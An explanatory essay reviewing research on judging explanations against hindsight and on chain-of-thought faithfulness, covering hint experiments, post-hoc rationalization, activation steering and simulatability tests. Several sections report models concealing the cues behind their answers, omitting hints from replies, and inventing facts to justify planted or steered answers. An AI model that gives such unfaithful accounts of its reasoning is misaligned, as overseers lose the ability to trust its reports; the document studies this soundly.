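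Resisting hindsight bias is also different from recognising which explanation would have predicted the outcome. A judge might correctly say that a fall in the shares had looked 50% likely before trading opened, but still wrongly think that investors reassessing the company's prospects explains the fall better than the missed forecast does. Another judge might wrongly think the fall had looked 90% likely, but correctly choose the missed forecast as the better explanation.

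Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the recognition task. The closest studies each test a part of it.

### Grading reasons written beforehand

Karvetski and colleagues used forecasters' written reasons to build a measure that tracked accuracy. GPT-4o rated how clearly each of 60 features was present, on a scale from 0 to 2, and a regression fitted to the forecasters' accuracy weighted the features. GPT-4o could detect features that go with accurate forecasts, but this doesn't show that it could identify which ones mattered.

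GPT-4o read each forecaster's probability as well as their reasons, and for individual forecasts the largest positive weight was on whether the two matched. The human raters in the original tournament saw only the reasons, so some of the model's advantage over them may come from having the probabilities. In a later experiment, people's ratings of how helpful the reasons were did slightly better than the model-based measure on individual forecasts, with correlations of 0.19 versus 0.16.

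Raters in the original tournament also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, although it was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast when the researchers considered all the features together.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses a model to grade the reasoning behind other models' forecasts, with criteria including use of sources and analysis of uncertainty. A high grade suggests that the work was careful, but not that the reasons made the outcome more probable.

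### Finding hindsight in news articles

In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six recent models to find passages in news articles that could trigger one of nine cognitive biases in a reader. A passage counts as a trigger for hindsight bias if it presents a known outcome as having been obvious and so hides how uncertain that outcome was. In one of their examples, a writer claims that a policy was obviously going to fail and that anyone paying attention could have predicted it. A passage does not count as a trigger if it reports that analysts disagreed at the time and that the critics turned out to be right.

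Two trained annotators labelled 50 articles, and a third person settled the final labels. Under those labels, 11 articles contained hindsight triggers. After reading ten labelled examples, the models flagged an average of 7.5 articles. Five of the models had F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.62 for hindsight bias. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only 1.7 articles on average and scored 0.13.

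The models made the opposite mistake with negativity bias, which they flagged in 39 articles when only 23 contained it. Fettach and De Bie think models respond to surface cues such as negative words and often fail to recognise whether a passage meets the conditions for the bias.

With only 11 positive cases, the differences between models could easily be noise. The models also had a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full codebook. Fettach and De Bie did not request any reasoning mode. Even the annotators often marked different passages for hindsight triggers, although they agreed better on which articles contained them than they did for any other bias.

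A model with a perfect score on this test could still fail the recognition task. "Anyone could have seen that the shares would fall after such a shortfall" would count as a trigger, yet it gives a reason to expect a fall. The remark about investors reassessing the company's prospects contains no trigger and favours neither a rise nor a fall.

### Judges that leave the label out of their reasons

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The models chose the better text in each pair and briefly explained why. The researchers labelled one text as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

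| | Chose the first text when its label said 2025 | Chose the first text when its label said 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

Labels about the source had a similar effect. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped.

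The models' stated reasons were qualities of the text, such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question can be sensible, since knowledge has changed since 1950, but a judge that does so should give the date as a reason. The same preference is harder to defend for stories. Both models are old now, and each percentage comes from only 100 pairs.

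A judge in the recognition task might respond the same way to a label saying that one explanation came before the event. If the judge cited only the explanations' content as its reasons, those reasons would not reveal the label's influence.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined how model judges' explanations change when the labels on the summaries they compare are false. Five small open models judged pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so they were similar in quality. The labels credited one summary to a language model and the other to older summarizing software. The researchers showed the labels correctly, swapped them, replaced them with meaningless badges or left them out.

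When the labels were swapped, judges that gave a direct verdict barely moved towards the summary the labels were supposed to favour. But their explanations changed a great deal, even when the verdict stayed the same. The average distance from their explanations without labels was between 0.75 and 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The distance of 0.75 looks too large. By the formula in the paper, it means that the numerical representations of two explanations point in mostly opposite directions, which would be odd for two comments on the same pair of summaries. The paper also doesn't compare this distance with how much an explanation changes after a harmless edit to the prompt. On a separate measure, the wording of explanations leaned towards the label in roughly 25% to 43% of cases for two of the models and at most about 10% for the other three. This is evidence that labels can alter a judge's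 reasons without altering its verdict, but the effect varies greatly between models.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations. It then has to score the summaries from those notes alone and cannot change them. When judges saw false labels and then the true ones, those that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for those that wrote notes first.

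Part of this improvement probably comes from ties. Without labels, the judges that wrote notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, while the direct judges almost never did. A judge's choice between two nearly identical texts has little basis, so it can easily change. A recognition test should therefore allow the answer "neither".

### Readers' misplaced trust

People face a similar problem when they read a model's explanation and have to decide whether to believe its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates eight difficult problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

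About 25 people saw each kind of explanation. One group read an argument that the answer was correct, a second read arguments for and against it, a third read R1's chain of thought, and a fourth read a summary of that chain of thought.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
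| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues use the last column as their measure of false trust. The argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding the argument against it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and of correct answers by 6.

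These differences are small for groups of this size. Even if every judgement were independent, chance alone would produce an 11-point gap more than 10% of the time. Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people who read the summary also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who read nothing. Every kind of explanation led to less false trust than no explanation.

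Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full chains of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, and it took no part in R1's reasoning.

### How a direct test could work

A test of the recognition task needs an answer key that does not depend on anyone's impression of the explanations. Asking experts afterwards which explanation was better would invite hindsight bias, which also threatens the lists of key events that Chi and colleagues used. The key could instead come from forecasts. For share prices, the procedure might be:

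1. After a company publishes its results but before trading opens, researchers save a file containing the report, the analysts' forecasts and recent news. A model reads the file and explains which way it expects the shares to move. The researchers seal this explanation with a timestamp.
2. After trading closes, they tell one new copy of the model that the shares fell and another that they rose. Each copy explains the result it was given, using only the saved file.
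3. The researchers remove dates, names of authors and any statement of the result from all three explanations.
4. A forecaster that does not know the result reads the file and estimates the chance of a fall. It does this once without an explanation and once with each of the three, in separate conversations.

The forecasting model's training cutoff has to come before the event. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) uses GPT-2, a model from 2019, as a rater because its training data contains nothing about later events. But the study warns that GPT-2's ratings can still reflect hindsight when it reads summaries by a newer model, because that model may have had access to the outcome. Saving the file before trading opens prevents this.

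Suppose the shares of two companies fell, and the forecaster gave these probabilities of a fall. The figures are invented.

| What the forecaster read | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| File only | 50% | 50% |
| File and sealed explanation | 70% | 60% |
| File and later explanation of a fall | 80% | 90% |
| File and later explanation of a rise | 20% | 50% |
| Average for the two later explanations | 50% | 70% |

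For company A, the judge should choose the sealed explanation, which cites the missed forecast. It improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. The later explanation of the fall, that costs grew faster than sales, has a larger gain of 0.21. But the later explanation of a rise, which cites record sales, is just as persuasive in the other direction, and nobody could have known before trading opened which of the two to write. Averaging the forecasts based on these two explanations is a crude way to allow for this, and it leaves the forecaster at 50%, with no gain.

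For company B, the sealed explanation cites slower sales growth and has a gain of 0.09. The later explanation of the fall cites a notice deep in the file that the company's largest customer is leaving. The explanation of a rise cites nothing to offset this and leaves the forecaster at 50%. The average forecast across these two explanations is 70%, a gain of 0.16, so the judge should choose the later explanation, which resembles the investigators' account of the fatigue crack.

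An explanation can also score well on a single case by luck. If company A's shares had risen, the sealed explanation would have worsened the score from 0.25 to 0.49. Researchers should therefore average the gains over many reports where the model gave the same kind of reason, including those where it suggested the wrong outcome.

Some pairs would still have gains too similar to rank. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in testing claims that a particular prompt edit changes a model's behaviour. It counts a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims are still plausible, because the AI investigator had thought them worth testing. A recognition test could likewise use pairs with clearly different gains, and add some with almost equal gains for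 which the right answer is "neither".

The judge would then learn that the shares fell and compare the sealed explanation with the later explanation of the fall. A judge that guessed would be right half the time. Researchers would need about 200 pairs of explanations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a judge that is right 60% of the time.

### What the pairs would have to match

The judge might choose correctly without considering what either explanation predicts. For example, if sealed explanations tended to be longer, a judge that preferred longer ones, as the human raters studied by Karvetski and colleagues did, would appear skilled.

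Detail and wording could also reveal that the writer of an explanation already knew the outcome. Someone who knows the result can mention only the facts that fit it, and may sound more certain or slip into the past tense. Alur and colleagues wrote a prompt that has a model check the reasoning behind confident, correct forecasts for signs that the forecaster knew the outcome. One sign it lists is past-tense language about future events. The same prompt could screen the explanations written after the outcome.

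If people write the sealed explanations and models write the rivals, style could reveal which is which. In informal trials by Underwood and colleagues, leading models were very good at telling real historical passages from imitations by other models. But *Represented but misread* (2026) cites studies in which models were poor at judging directly whether a person or an AI had written a text, and different models erred in different directions. Having the same model write every explanation avoids the problem.

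Another model could then rewrite all the explanations to the same length, in the same tense and with the same number of facts from the file. Because rewriting might strengthen or weaken an explanation, the forecaster should read the rewritten versions. Researchers could also train a simple classifier on features such as length and the number of confident words. If it picked the right answers more often than chance, models could still use those features as a shortcut.

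The judge's training data should also end before the event, or the judge may favour whichever explanation the newspapers settled on. Researchers should report results separately for pairs like company A's and pairs like company B's, because a judge that only detects which explanation came first would do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

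## When a model settles on an answer first and gives reasons second

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented evidence that people often explain their own choices incorrectly because they have little direct access to the mental processes behind them. In one study, 52 shoppers were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

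In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

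Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices from general beliefs about what usually causes such choices. They had students read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. If people who never had an experience describe its effect the same way as people who did, the description probably comes from a shared theory. Such a theory will sometimes be right, when the plausible cause is also the real one.

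Confabulation means giving false or invented reasons without meaning to deceive. Doctors first used the word for patients with brain damage, and writers such as Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, now use it for language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a case in healthy people, a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

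Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also wrote that their studies do not rule out that people could sometimes report their thinking accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have misread the stocking study, because the study concerns the causes of a decision and not the process of deciding. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed best.

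### Hidden cues

Researchers test language models in a similar way. They add an irrelevant cue to a question, check whether the answer changes, and see whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to example questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically influenced the models' answers but were never mentioned in the chains of thought.

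Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and again with hints towards a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five kinds of hint that added text produced 10,276 such switches. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. As a check, Young searched the reasoning for keywords and had three other models judge any reasoning without a match.

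| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the check |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

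The two methods' results differ most in the cases involving the professor. The keyword search counted any reasoning that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the reasoning relied on it. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time but often gave other reasons for agreeing.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young used more explicit hints and a broader judging standard, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Some answers may also have switched to the suggested one by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. Chance switches matter most for the hint about a previous answer, which had the fewest switches,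 650 in 5,976 attempts.

Many models write their reasoning separately from the reply that a user sees. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its replies. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in their replies. A simpler explanation is that replies are short and omit most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

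Models sometimes invent facts as well as leaving out causes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when Llama 4 Maverick followed a planted claim that The Hague is in Douglas County, it wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska. In their reasoning, models claimed to know the planted answer independently in 3.6% to 15.2% of the cases where they followed it, depending on the model. Those rates are overestimates, because about 40% of the cases checked by hand were false alarms.

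### Changing the reasoning or the question

Leaving out a hint makes a model's explanation incomplete, but it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models needed their reasoning by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it didn't need that half. Young reports that the results varied substantially between tasks.

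Inserted mistakes are harder to interpret. Suppose a model can work out 7 × 8 without writing anything down, and a researcher inserts "7 × 8 = 54" into its reasoning. Answering 56 is better than following the mistake, but it also means the written reasoning did not determine the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that training models to be helpful and correct may encourage them to ignore their own reasoning in such cases.

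Cox and colleagues ran similar tests on five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each combination of model and question type, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Replacing the reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer usually changed more answers. On questions about anachronisms, removing the reasoning changed 2% to 14% of answers, while the opposing argument changed 52% to 78%. The models rarely needed the reasoning to reach these answers, but they often changed an answer when the reasoning contradicted it.

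Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalization without planting a hint or editing the reasoning. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" In an invented example, a model says that river A is longer than river B, giving their lengths as 900 km and 850 km. Asked in a separate conversation whether B is longer than A, it says yes and swaps the figures. At least one of these explanations must be false, although either would look reasonable alone.

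Cox and colleagues report that Arcuschin and colleagues found systematic leanings towards yes or no, which the models then justified in their chains of thought. A single contradiction, by contrast, could be an ordinary mistake. The models' justifications resemble Bloomberg's two explanations for the price of Treasury bonds, except that the models change their reasons to fit their own answers.

### Looking for the answer before the reasoning

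The experts who labelled chains of thought for Shen and colleagues attributed 41.7% of the unfaithful ones to reasoning that justified a predetermined answer, but they could judge only from the text. Cox and colleagues examined the models' internals.

Their five models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. One question asked whether there is an anachronism in a sentence about a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Others asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The procedure had three steps:

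1. For 500 questions of each kind, they recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text, just before it began its reasoning.
2. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes".
3. For 500 new questions, they scored how closely the activations pointed in that direction.

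They used a statistic called AUC to measure how well these scores predicted the final answers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answers "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it answers "no". Suppose two "yes" questions score 0.8 and 0.4, and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1. The "yes" question has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

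| Kind of question | AUC, lowest to highest of the five models | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. It was lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most on average. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out the answers to these problems while reasoning.

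The individual results fit this explanation less well. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the AUC was much higher. On logical deduction, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet this model had the highest AUC of the five. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC, and reasoning did not help it. Removing the reasoning also changed no more than 20% of the correct answers on logical deduction. A low AUC may therefore sometimes mean that the method was too simple to detect an answer the model could already have given.

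A high AUC doesn't necessarily mean the model has made a decision, either. If the activations encode that iPhones and the Second World War don't belong together, they will predict the answer to the question about Iwo Jima. Cox and colleagues accept a similar explanation. They think the directions represent general ideas such as "impossible", which determine the answer in the context of a particular question.

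### Pushing a model towards the other answer

To test whether these directions affect the answer, Cox and colleagues changed the activations while the model was writing. At each token, they added a multiple of the direction:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". For comparison, the model was also pushed by the same amount in random directions perpendicular to the original one.

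The model was asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Lionel Messi had shot a free throw, which is a basketball shot. Normally it began with a true statement and answered no. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered yes. The question and the evidence hadn't changed, but the model supplied a different "fact" to suit the new answer. This is a very clear case of post-hoc rationalization, although the researchers induced it.

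The push changed answers more often than random pushes did in every combination of model and task, and the difference was especially large for the two biggest models. Random pushes also changed many answers. A strong enough push can damage a model's reasoning so much that its answers are random, which changes about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions.

The reasoning did not always support the new answer. In one case, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind answers that the push had made wrong. These are its verdicts on a random sample of 200:

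| Type of reasoning | Cases |
|---|---|
| False premises that support the answer, as with Messi | 47 |
| True premises that do not support the answer, as with the limes | 40 |
| False premises that do not support the answer either | 108 |
| No fault found | 5 |

Cox and colleagues argue that coherent but false reasoning shows that the push left the models' ability to reason intact. That may be true in cases like Messi's, but more than half of the sample had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Many of these changed answers may come from a general breakdown in the models' reasoning.

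The push also continued while the model was writing its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly, without changing the answer the model had already settled on. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the push before the model answers to separate the two effects, but have not done so.

They repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a model with extra training in reasoning. The AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it was above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, pushing in that direction changed barely more answers than pushing in a random direction. They speculate that reasoning models rely more on the text they write.

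### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of finding a model's answer partway through its reasoning: reading its activations, interrupting it and making it answer immediately, and having a second model judge from the text so far whether the first had reached an answer.

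On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the activations and the forced answers revealed the final answer long before the text did. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The activations indicated one option with over 90% confidence from the start, and that confidence stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%.

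On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the activation-based and text-based methods improved, with 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so even on hard questions some of that model's text lagged behind its activations.

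These results support the reply that reasoning written on hard problems helps produce the answer. But difficulty depends on the model, since a better model may simply recall an answer that another has to work out in writing. When Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 of different sizes on MMLU, the answer was generally easier to detect at the start in larger models.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. Some of this text may be genuine checking, as when a person who is sure of a sum goes through it again, usually without changing the answer. When DeepSeek-R1's confidence was not consistently high, it wrote about twice as many reconsiderations and sudden realizations per step as when it was. On a question about Python code, it first favoured an answer that was correct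 for an old version of the language. After it identified the difference between versions, both its text and its activations moved to the right answer.

Reading answers from activations can also mislead because activations contain information about the word the model is about to write, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and looked at the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate. A simple readout identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, about chance. When the next candidate is also the final answer, a researcher could mistake information about the next word for evidence that the model has already decided.

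This was not true of every model and task. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a different readout identified the final answer much better than the next candidate. The objection also applies less to Cox and colleagues, who took their measurements before the reasoning began, when the answer was not about to appear.

The written steps also matter in Han and colleagues' puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B got 17.8% of them right when it answered directly, about the same as guessing, and 51.1% when it reasoned first. Since the model could only guess before it reasoned, it had no correct answer to rationalize.

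A model that has not settled on an answer may still lean toward one, in a way that affects its reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how confident small models were before they wrote anything. On common-sense questions, when Mistral-7B was more confident, its reasoning was shorter, included less about why the other options were wrong and was more likely to support its original answer. These are correlations, and easy questions may need less reasoning. But the reasoning was least likely to correct a wrong answer when the model was confident in it.

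### Influence and faithfulness

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that reasoning can change a model's answer and still be unfaithful, or leave the answer unchanged and still be faithful. They had models answer multiple-choice questions before reasoning, then measured the probability of the final answer after each step of the reasoning.

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, changed their initial answer in 25% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, changed theirs in 65%. They were also less certain at the start, and their confidence in the final answer often rose sharply near the end of the reasoning.

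The low rate for reasoning models seems to conflict with Cox and colleagues' suggestion that such models rely on the text they write. This may be because Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly used tests where earlier research had found that reasoning helped little. When reasoning models did change their answers, they corrected mistakes more often than instruction-tuned models did.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. They looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer and found two patterns that break the simple rule:

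- R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became more confident in the suggested answer as it reasoned, without acknowledging the hint. The reasoning helped to produce the answer but left out an important cause, so it was influential and unfaithful.
- QwQ-32B was already confident in the suggested answer before it reasoned, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning barely affected the answer but named a real cause of it.

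Removing or corrupting a model's stated reasoning tests how much that reasoning influences the answer. Adding a hidden hint to the prompt tests whether the reasoning leaves out a particular cause of the answer. A model can pass either test and fail the other. An explanation that acknowledges the hint may still leave out other causes that nobody tested for.

### When a late reason is correct

A reason can be correct even if the model writes it after settling on an answer. In the question about Iwo Jima, the model may detect the anachronism as soon as it processes the word "iPhone", and then write that iPhones did not exist during the war. That explanation identifies what produced the answer. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

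Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether a model settled on its answer first, since a model can write equally sensible reasons for an answer it remembers. Suppose a model answers that a sentence about Iwo Jima contains an anachronism and cites the iPhone in it. A researcher could replace the iPhone with a field radio. If the model still answered that the sentence contained an anachronism, the iPhone probably did not determine its original answer. Simulatability tests extend this idea by checking whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers to many altered questions.

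Explanations that a model writes after its final answer need the same kind of check, because they cannot have helped to produce that answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify text by a teenage author, learned the correct answer and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and it was describing its own reasoning in those of the 68 that the researchers read. The study treats such explanations as plausible text, not a record of how the models reached their judgements. DeepSeek V4 may still have been right that it relied on a stereotype. Researchers could test this by removing the supposedly adolescent features, such as enthusiasm about sport, and seeing whether the model chose a different author.

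## Testing a model's account of itself by what it lets others predict

Removing a feature that a model cites tests one claim in its explanation. Researchers can test the whole explanation by measuring its counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read it can predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. The observer is usually another language model, because a test may need thousands of predictions.

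### How the test works

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes an example about staff turnover. The question is whether a woman aged 31 to 40 will soon leave her company. She has a bachelor's degree and a low-paid entry-level job in sales, and she has been at the company for no more than two years.

1. The model answers and explains. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered yes, mainly because she had been there for such a short time.
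2. Researchers alter the question. In the new version, she has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years.
3. An observer reads the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and predicts the model's new answer.
4. The observer predicts again, this time with the model's explanation as well.
5. The model answers the altered question separately, and the researchers check both predictions.

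GPT-5.2 now answered that she would stay. All five observers predicted this when they had its explanation.

The simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. An observer that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so the study divides the gain by the room for improvement. It calls the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

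NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.3, so the explanations reduced the observer's errors by 30%. This is a net figure, since the explanations may have corrected 14 wrong predictions and made five correct ones wrong. An NSG of 1 means that the observer made no errors with the explanations, and a negative NSG means that it did worse with them.

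### Results for 18 models

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, each an original and an altered version. The questions covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model's explanations helped the observers on average. The table includes the models with the lowest and highest NSG.

| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanations | With explanations | NSG |
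|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but a small model had the highest score, and the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. All 18 models date from 2025.

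The observers often predicted that the model's answer would change when it did not, and some of the gain came from reducing this error. When the answer stayed the same, one observer, GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer look well supported, whether or not it gave the real reason for that answer.

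The averages also hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers' predictions much worse, with an NSG of −30.4%.

In a separate count covering ten models, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading 5.8% to 15.1% of the explanations, depending on the model. The study calls these explanations highly misleading, but the count includes cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway, so it is an upper limit on how often an explanation misled all five.

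In one such case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited "the principle of not taking active measures" to cause direct harm. When the researchers swapped everyone's gender, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models chose to swerve.

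The men died in both versions, which suggests that gender influenced the models, although neither explanation mentions it. However, each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. The researchers measured the effect of chance for two other models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. Always predicting the most likely answer would have given an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG was about 35% for both, so chance explains only a minority of the remaining errors.

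### What a model may know about itself

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behavior, even if the model didn't write it. Ning and colleagues allowed for this with their borrowed explanations of experiments. For the same reason, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

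| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | With an outsider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

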